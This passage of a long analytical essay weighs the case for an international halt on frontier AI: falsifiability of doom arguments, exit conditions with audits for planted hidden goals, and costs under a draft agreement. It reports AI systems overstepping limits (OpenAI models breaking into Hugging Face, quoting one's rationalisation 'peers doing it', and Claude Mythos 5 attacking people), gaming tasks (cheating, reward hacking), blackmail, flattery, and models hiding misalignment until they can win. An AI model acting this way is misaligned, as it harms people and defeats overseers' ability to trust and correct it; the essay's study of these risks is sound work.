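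Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group predicts that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate covers only the wait itself, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

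Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the many years Lifland thinks people need to make superintelligence safe. Amodei, by contrast, regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would show China that the United States was serious only if China could see that American research had really stopped, and research is the hardest part of a halt to inspect.

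## Falsifiability and the conditions for ending a halt

Critics often call the case for a halt unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. They may mean that nothing people could observe beforehand would refute the prediction of catastrophe, or that no evidence could ever satisfy the demand for verification. These charges are independent, since someone could predict disaster on purely theoretical grounds and still name a test that would change their mind, or predict nothing and reject every test.

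### Whether the theory of doom predicts anything

Barnett and colleagues make the first charge in their 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that the book's theory should predict something about existing AI systems, because it is about what current training methods do to a system's goals, and companies have already trained many systems with those methods. They don't expect anyone to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence.

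The book's online supplement does offer some evidence, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering users after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and admire Hitler, so these cases fit a theory of "human drives" better.

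In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies with the stranger case of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got its users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also points out that Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction from its developer not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Barnett and colleagues dismiss odd behaviour under hostile prompts because a superintelligence need not face such prompts, but Grok's instruction wasn't meant to be hostile.

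It would not be very reassuring if AIs had human drives. S.K. remarks that aligning an AI that has them might be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. The theory that AIs have such drives is also hard to refute, since people have done almost everything, from running soup kitchens to committing genocide. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, one of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned, in words Großmann quotes, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". People make similar excuses, and this one did not make the break-in any less serious.

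Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues think one could explain away anybody's good behaviour in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody takes the idea seriously.

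People trust the cookies because billions of people have shared food and hardly any of them were poisoners. There is no such record for AI systems capable of taking over, because there haven't been any. Still, the cookie example shows that Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that training makes bad goals likely, not just list bad goals that would fit the behaviour.

Their main argument for this is the analogy with evolution, which Barnett and colleagues attack in some detail. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think training is more like the way a brain learns, with results that are much easier to predict than evolution's. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

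A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects that developers choose only a scoring rule and a method of updating, both simple enough to fit in DNA, and that the weights follow from these. Both are partly right, because training gives developers fine control over what a model does in the situations they train it on, but much less over what it does elsewhere, as with the two reward functions that agree on every observed case. The moneylending example has the same weakness, since many medieval Europeans became bankers despite learning that lending at interest was a sin.

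Barnett and colleagues' strongest point may be that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before chatbots, did not predict that systems this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly, then said their theory had always allowed for it.

Supporters sometimes credit MIRI with predicting reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another forum commenter traces it to ordinary AI research. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track moved back and forth along one straight stretch. These cases count against crediting MIRI with foresight, but they are still evidence for its worry.

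Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science because it describes immensely powerful beings that don't exist, relies on long chains of reasoning, and culminates in the end of the world. That description is accurate, but astronomers have also correctly predicted things nobody had seen. The commenters' best reply is that a logical argument can be valid without an experiment. The argument still needs true premises, and researchers can test some of them, such as the claim that models learn goals their developers did not intend.

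### Predicting the end without the middle

Matthew Barnett had raised the issue before the essay, in an online discussion of MIRI's plans. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless there was a global pause. He argued that a theory good enough to justify their confidence should also make new predictions about the years before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle.

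An eventual outcome is sometimes easier to predict than its timing. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of atoms, whereas nobody has observed even one civilisation build a superintelligence. The position MIRI claims is more like that of an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact, but the astronomer can also predict where the asteroid will be next Tuesday, which others can check before the impact.

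Some of MIRI's defenders reply that a theory is only falsifiable relative to a rival. Suppose one person thinks that AI systems behave well because they are aligned, and another thinks they will behave well until they can win. Both expect good behaviour this year, so observing it would refute neither theory, and the optimist's would be as untested as the pessimist's.

The two theories are not equally falsifiable. An AI takeover would refute the optimist at once, but no number of quiet years would refute a pessimist who never says when the takeover will come. This is logically correct but of little use to a government, because the observation that would refute the optimist is the catastrophe the government wants to prevent.

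A pessimist can avoid the problem by giving probabilities. Say a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the pessimist is right, and the pessimist expects a 10% chance of a takeover attempt in each year after AI reaches some stated level. Ten years at that level without an attempt would lower the reader's confidence in the pessimist to about 26%. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligence, so years without an attempt before anyone builds it don't count against them in this way. S.K. adds that no current model could take over or survive on its own, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying.

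But people who use this defence have to be consistent about bad behaviour too. If seeing a certain kind of misbehaviour would make you more confident in a theory, not seeing it must make you less confident, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose you give the theory of alien drives a 50% chance, and you expect to see some kind of misbehaviour with 30% probability if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. Your confidence should rise to 75% if you see the misbehaviour and fall to about 44% if you don't. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call good behaviour weak evidence, but they can't cite MechaHitler as evidence while saying that good behaviour is no evidence at all.

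The first charge is partly right about the book, which states its conclusions far more confidently than its evidence allows. The charge is weaker against the argument from unverifiability, which needs only a risk too large to ignore. But supporters of a halt still have to give some reason to think the risk is that large, and if observations can't settle the matter, people will fall back on what they already believed.

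### What would change people's minds

This is roughly what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together for eight weeks in spring 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

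At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 25% among worried participants and 0.10% among sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

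The organisers also asked participants to name observations, mostly possible by 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI system could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So neither side's view was strictly unfalsifiable, but even the best evidence they named would leave them almost as far apart.

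The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The exact figures matter less than how little the participants changed their forecasts, since there were only 22 of them and AI has progressed so much since 2023.

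Some people try to settle such disputes with bets, but a pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. Two commenters on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay discussed a bet that pays the pessimist first. The optimist pays $1,000 now, and at the end of 2034 the pessimist pays back $2,000, adjusted for growth in the world's stock markets, if the world is still normal enough for money to matter. Leaving aside the risk that the pessimist doesn't pay, this is a good deal for the pessimist only if the chance that money stops mattering by then is above 50%. But the pessimist also wins if AI makes everyone so rich that money loses its value, so the bet is about whether AI will transform the world and can't distinguish a disastrous outcome from a very good one.

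Barnett and colleagues say they lack specific evidence of AIs secretly plotting against people. Their claim that companies make each generation of models safer is also falsifiable, and the record since GPT-5 is mixed because GPT-5.6 Sol took severely unwanted actions more often than the model before it.

METR's suspicion that a model with very few faults might be hiding them is harder to test. If good and bad behaviour were both reasons for worry, nothing a model did could reassure anyone. METR avoids this problem by specifying that evidence from deep access to the company's internal systems could settle the question. Anyone who argues from hidden misalignment should also specify what evidence could settle it.

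### Three ways a halt might end

The second charge concerns the exit condition, which is what somebody would have to show before governments lifted a halt. Premise 1 is falsifiable, because a method that worked would refute it. But supporters of a halt might reject test results because the model might be pretending, studies of its internals because the theory behind them is untested, and proofs because the specification might be wrong. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they would rule out every kind of evidence, and nobody could meet the exit condition.

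Three proposed conditions differ a good deal on this.

| Condition for ending the halt | Who would decide | What evidence would count | Could people gather it during a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody is named | Surveys of scientists and the public | Yes, but scientists would need research to base their opinions on |
| Years of success at solving alignment problems, and agreement that the methods work for superintelligence | World leaders, above all those of the United States and China | Results from models that the treaty still allows | Partly, as the hardest problems may appear only in forbidden models |
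| A solution to the problem of control | Nobody is named | Unclear | Only if the solution needs no testing on more capable systems |

The first condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which doesn't specify how broad a consensus has to be. That consensus is far off. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. A government could turn the statement into a rule by requiring, for example, that fewer than 5% of researchers hold that view in two surveys three years apart.

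But scientists influence one another. In the forecasting experiment, participants said that seeing their peers change their minds was among the things most likely to change their own. If a thousand researchers agree because fifty of them studied the evidence and the rest trusted the fifty, the consensus is about as strong as evidence as those fifty opinions. Companies would also have a strong incentive to hire and promote researchers who expected superintelligence to be safe.

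Scher and colleagues ask for more. They suggest requiring a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They add that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse. Each addition makes sense, but it also lowers the chance that all the conditions will be met. If eight independent conditions each had a 70% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 6%.

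Researchers could start building the track record immediately. Scher and colleagues name problems that companies haven't solved in existing models, including lying, reward hacking and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers could keep working on these problems during a halt and measure their progress.

However, Scher and colleagues also expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, when people could not recover from a failure. If success with weaker models is good evidence about a superintelligence, then Barnett and colleagues are at least partly right that people can learn from each generation. If it isn't, a halt prevents anyone from building the systems that could provide good evidence. The monitored project might avoid this dilemma by increasing capability in small steps, but the halt would then have to end before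 the most important evidence was available.

Scher and colleagues also foresee a less orderly ending, in which a halt could end without meeting anyone's conditions. Leaders who suspected that somebody was secretly building a superintelligence might have to choose between accepting that risk and abandoning the treaty to build one themselves.

Yampolskiy says he expects that his condition for ending a halt, a solution to the control problem, will never be met, but it's difficult to see what he would accept as a solution. In the Into the Impossible interview, he says that no human could check a proof a billion pages long, and that someone at one level of intelligence can't solve problems for agents at a much higher level. A computer could check the proof, but he doesn't trust an unbroken chain of checkers either. Thirty years without a solution would not prove that none exists. He may be right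 about all this, but it would be clearer to ask for a permanent ban.

### How good is good enough?

For the Scientific American opinion article, Tamlyn Hunt told Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, that such a great danger called for essentially perfect solutions. Leike gave the most common reply to demands for certainty. He said that nothing in the real world is perfect, but "there is a 'good enough' and 'not good enough'", and that the threshold between them depends on how the technology develops.

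Hunt then asked what would happen if AI suddenly improved itself to superintelligence before anyone had strong solutions. Leike said, "You already know the answer to this question."

Leike is right that perfection is the wrong standard. Hunt's argument against this view assumes that AI will become superintelligent almost overnight and then exploit any hole, however tiny. If development is slower, people may find some of the holes before AI exploits them. But a standard that moves with the technology has the same fault as one that nothing can satisfy. Critics can always call the evidence inadequate while companies call it sufficient, so someone has to write the standard down before the evidence comes in.

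Hunt had a similar argument with Yampolskiy, who agreed that any solution would be probabilistic but thought one might still be better than nothing. Yampolskiy guessed that safety research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought it was more like going from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. In both estimates the research doubles the chance, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten billion, and neither person gave any evidence that could decide between them.

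The earlier comparison of building with waiting gives one way to set a threshold for ending a halt. The risk of catastrophe would have to be below about 4.8% if a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as success is good, and below about 1% if it is 100 times as bad. People will disagree about those multiples, but they can at least argue about a specific threshold, which a company might then fail to meet.

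### Whether anyone can verify alignment once and for all

Großmann rejects the idea of waiting for a solution. MIRI wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", and Großmann takes this to assume that researchers could solve the problem once and development could then safely resume. Großmann argues that the target of alignment keeps changing, partly because of "performative target shift", in which AI systems can change the values by which people judge them.

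Großmann illustrates the problem of falsifiability with a hypothetical AI that invents the transformer in 2000. Everyone would have considered this helpful, but if transformers later did great harm, people could look back and call the AI misaligned. Anyone who judges alignment by outcomes can find misalignment behind almost any disaster, and no developer can ever show that it is absent. Courts deal with this in negligence cases by asking what the defendant could have known at the time. Großmann likewise wants people to judge alignment against a target fixed beforehand.

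Großmann also argues that aligned systems can form a harmful group. In one experiment, researchers compared single AI systems with organisations of several, all built from models trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the principles. A certificate for one system would therefore be weak evidence about a thousand copies working together.

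Großmann accepts that "good enough" AI suffices for many uses but points out that rare failures accumulate. If a model fails once in a billion uses and people use it ten billion times a day, it fails ten times a day. Failures can also spread when systems copy themselves or learn from one another.

Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay protections people already need. Society should keep monitoring the effects of AI, make institutions more resilient, and hold the people who deploy AI responsible for what it does. If AI agents swamp a public consultation with comments, for example, the developers and the agency should fix the problem together.

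This is a good argument against relying on a one-time certificate, but a weaker one against a halt. A halt would give governments more time to strengthen their institutions. Großmann's measures also depend on people noticing harm and adapting, which works for a flood of comments but not for the sudden, irreversible takeover in premise 3. To end a halt safely, it would be enough to show that an AI won't seize power or kill large numbers of people, without showing that it shares all human values. Almost everyone already agrees on this narrower target. Großmann would answer that people can't list every route to catastrophe in advance, so even this assurance would need regular renewal.

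### An exit condition, and how it might fail

An exit condition should therefore name a decision-maker, fix the target in advance, rely on evidence that people can gather during a halt, and expire.

> A developer may train one new system, using at most three times the computation of the last approved one, if independent auditors have met two conditions over the previous two years. First, they must have been the first to find 30 different serious flaws in a row in models people are using, with none coming to light first through an accident, a user or an attacker. Second, they must have found the hidden goal in each of 30 models that a rival team secretly altered. The new system must then pass an audit by the same people before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Approval lasts one year.

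A written list would define serious flaws, including breaking into computers without permission, sabotaging work and deceiving supervisors. The United States and China would each audit the other's models, since each has good reason to look hard for flaws. Auditors would have to demonstrate every flaw they reported, to stop either country from inventing flaws to hold the other back.

The condition is hard to meet. In 2026 alone, the Hugging Face break-in and Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people during a security exercise would each have reset the count to zero, because people learned of those flaws only when the models did something wrong. When auditors at Anthropic looked for a planted goal, they had only one model to examine, and one team in four still failed to find it.

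It also looks achievable during a halt. People would still be using existing models, so flaws would keep turning up, and rival teams could plant goals in those models, using the small amounts of further training that the draft agreement allows. Auditors are already making progress on both tasks.

Thirty successes in a row would give 95% confidence that auditors miss fewer than about one flaw in ten. Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerously misaligned, that the auditors miss a tenth of those, and that they pass 90% of the safe ones. A system that passed would then have about a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, which is below the 4.8% threshold but slightly above the 1% threshold.

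The condition is weakest against a system like Tarn's, which became misaligned by accident and hides it until it can win. The first half of the condition tests auditors on accidental flaws that eventually become apparent, and the second half tests them on hidden goals that were deliberately planted. Neither tests them on flaws that are both accidental and hidden, because a flaw must be found before it can be used in a test. If auditors caught only half of such systems, an approved system would have a 5.8% chance of being misaligned, which is above even the more lenient bar.

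The risk also grows with each approval. Starting from the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need seven approvals to pass 10²⁷, which would take at least 14 years. If each approved system had a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 8%, or 3.6% if only the last three were capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments would probably have to require more than 30 successes as the systems became more powerful. They would also have to allow for better training methods, which could make each step much bigger than a factor of three.

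Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that these audits take place before the critical moment, so they can't show what happens after it. The same is true of any evidence that can be collected without taking the risk. Since they say they don't want a permanent halt, they need to explain which evidence of this kind would be enough to end a halt. Their hope that people with enhanced intelligence will solve alignment doesn't answer this, because those people will also have to decide what evidence to accept. Barnett and colleagues would more likely object to the 14 years.

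## Cost: which development a halt would stop

How much beneficial AI development a halt would stop depends on the proposal, though critics often say it would stop all of it. Stop AI's proposed permanent ban comes closest to that, because it covers any general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, including the chatbots people use now. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would stop much less, and they wrote it partly to preserve access to existing AI.

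### What people could still build

| Status under the draft agreement | AI work |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Running existing models, on chips that inspectors monitor if the group is large; training a model with less than 10²² FLOP; research on particular applications, such as diagnosis, drug discovery, materials or climate modelling |
| Allowed under supervision | Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, using approved methods; larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, if officials grant an exemption; restricted research that officials class as "controlled" |
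| Forbidden | Training any other model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP; using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further; most research into better general-purpose training methods and better AI chips |

The draft's limit on new general models would prevent anyone from training DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe both as close to, but not at, the frontier in 2025. People could keep using their copies and train them further, but the further training could use only about 2% of the computation that went into the originals.

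Old models could still become more useful. The draft mostly restricts research on training and chips, so people could probably go on finding better prompts and tools for existing models. This can make a big difference, as better scaffolding did to GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws. (It is also a way for dangerous abilities to grow during a halt.)

A later halt would let people keep more models. An agreement that took effect in August 2025 would have let them keep the models that existed then, and one that took effect now might also let them keep GPT-6 Astra. But Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because governments would then have to police the use of models as well as training. The promise that people can keep existing models is therefore less secure than it was in 2025.

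Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's restrictions on research would do negligible damage outside AI, but they cover advances in manufacturing AI chips. Some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips, so a ban on improving them would probably slow progress in phones as well.

### Whether narrow systems are enough

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²² FLOP to train, so its developers would not have needed permission under the draft. But EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the draft allows. The developers of a successor to ESM3 could ask for an exemption, but the United States or China could veto it, and officials might well worry that the model could help someone design a weapon.

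Even if officials granted every such exemption, narrow systems might still be a poor substitute for general ones. In the comments on the online essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, one reader proposes speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. The essay's author replies that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can do many kinds of human work. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines depended on other industries, such as helium liquefaction. The author therefore doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing, and says that general agents are risky precisely because they are useful.

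This is a good argument that a halt would give up benefits, but it doesn't show that medicine would stall. People did eventually build the helium plants. Under a halt, researchers would still have today's general models to help them plan clinical trials, write software and search the literature. The comparison is therefore between narrow systems plus today's general models and the better general models that a halt would prevent.

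Nobody knows how large that difference is. Supporters of a halt can't easily call it small, though, because they fear superintelligence for the same abilities that would make it useful. The essay cites Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI quickly invents advanced nanotechnology and uses it to kill everyone. An AI capable of that could presumably also cure many diseases.

### What critics say people would lose

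Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative.

But the tangible benefits come from systems that already exist, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using those. The Sanders–Casar bill might not, if courts read its list of forbidden traits literally. The benefits of future systems are predictions, as are the risks. ITIF's argument about China is more convincing. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with a pause in the United States alone, so Americans would give up benefits while the danger from Chinese systems remained.

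Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which proposes stricter rules than the draft. One of them is oversight of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips. The review describes the book's plan as "a complete ban on research" into a technology that already improves health and productivity. That description does not fit the draft, which encourages medical research that uses AI.

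The review also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares saying that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". They are probably right about how people live now. But the measures could also delay better treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, and someone who has it may have only a few years to wait.

Neither ITIF nor Reason estimates how much people would lose. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during a ten-year delay. At Bostrom's rate the total would be about 620 million, including deaths that no medicine could have prevented, so "nearly a billion" is about 50% too high. But 620 million is still an enormous number, and the time needed to test and distribute new cures doesn't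 reduce it much, because a delay in discovering the cures would delay their distribution too.

These deaths count against a halt only to the extent that superintelligence would have gone well. The essay's author accepts this, and would gladly delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A decade's delay for one point could therefore cause nearly eight times as many deaths as it prevented, while a year's delay for ten points would prevent about 13 times as many as it caused. The author opposes a pause mainly because they think the risk is very low and waiting would barely reduce it.

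### Which of Bostrom's assumptions matter

Bostrom's simplest model, like the earlier example, compares building superintelligence now with never building it, for people who have 40 years left on average. But Bostrom assumes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so they would have about 1,400 years left instead of the example's 1,000. That raises the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 96% to 97%.

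That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the present 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Without discounting, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

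(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then build. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should build once the risk is below 18.6%. The table uses that pace. Bostrom calculates the waits in the first three rows, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which building beats never building | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
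|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with discounting, and life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| 60 years after success | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 60 years after success, with discounting | 15% | 12.8 years | 21.5 years |

So somebody who expects superintelligence to bring good but ordinary medical progress should want to wait more than a decade, even on Bostrom's terms.

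The pace of safety research matters just as much. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and people discount the future by 3% a year. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, about as long as many supporters of a halt want. If research achieves nothing, people should never build superintelligence. But with a starting risk of 20%, slow research is a reason to build immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

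Besides leaving out future generations, Bostrom's model adds up expected years of life, so by its measure a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Most people would probably disagree, since survivors can rebuild and have children.

Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. That seems a reasonable condition for imposing such a risk on everyone. But a halt also harms people who may not have agreed to it. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and people who can wait might easily outvote them.

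### Safety research without the newest models

A halt might also slow the research that is supposed to make it safe to resume development. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have built AGI but not yet released it, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it would be like. He thinks they would make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly rapid progress for about another year, until they had made the easy discoveries. If so, a pause at that point would improve safety more than an equally long pause now.

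However, Bostrom's model puts all the danger from AI misalignment at the moment of launch, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. If a superintelligence could escape from a laboratory in the same way, researchers couldn't get the windfall without running the risk they were trying to avoid. Bostrom's late pause makes sense if developers can contain the system, but under premise 3 they can't.

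Scher and colleagues discuss a similar plan, in which companies pause briefly and have early AGIs do the alignment research. They concede this might work if developers were much more careful than they are today. But early AGIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Researchers would also need good reason to believe the AGIs were either aligned or unable to sabotage the work, and that is hard to establish for the reasons that support premise 1.

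Under the draft agreement, inspectors would look for unfamiliar training methods, and a better way of training models to be honest would be one. If it also made the models more useful, as training on human feedback did, officials would have to decide whether it was safety research or an illegal improvement. The draft lets them approve new methods and exempt activities they consider safe, but alignment researchers would still spend a lot of time asking for permission.

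### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and inspectors could monitor where those people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Governments would punish forbidden research, perhaps severely.

How oppressive this would be depends partly on how many people governments watched. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of the technology. Watching 5,000 specialists would resemble what governments already do to protect nuclear secrets, but watching millions would be mass surveillance. Governments might be tempted to go that far if better training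 methods made small groups with ordinary computers dangerous.

Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler precedent. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to find peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills.

The agreement would also give two governments a great deal of power. The United States and China could each veto exemptions for large training runs, and countries that stayed outside would have trouble buying AI chips. Bostrom warns that tight global enforcement might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarianism. Such enforcement would also leave nowhere for AI development to continue if the halt lasted longer than it should. A looser ban with exemptions for national security could move AI from companies to armies, where the public has less oversight and leaders might use it to stage a coup.

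Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This reply is strong against anyone who wants an unregulated race, but weaker against supporters of licensing, who also want to restrain companies and might need less surveillance to do it. It also applies only if somebody aligns a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Those safeguards would help, but the governments they are meant to restrain would have to maintain them for decades.

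### How much of "all beneficial development" is true

Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead in AI and possibly expose sensitive information to inspectors. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to be ready for a much longer one. The deaths Bostrom counts would increase with every extra year, so critics can fairly ask how much further the later decades would reduce the risk.

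Critics are right that a halt under the draft agreement would stop the development of general-purpose AI more capable than the models that existed when it began, but it would not stop all AI development. Hospitals could still use AI to read scans, carmakers could develop self-driving software, chemists could train models to search for drugs, and everyone could keep using most or all of the existing general models. People would lose, or wait longer for, whatever benefits only more capable general-purpose systems could bring.
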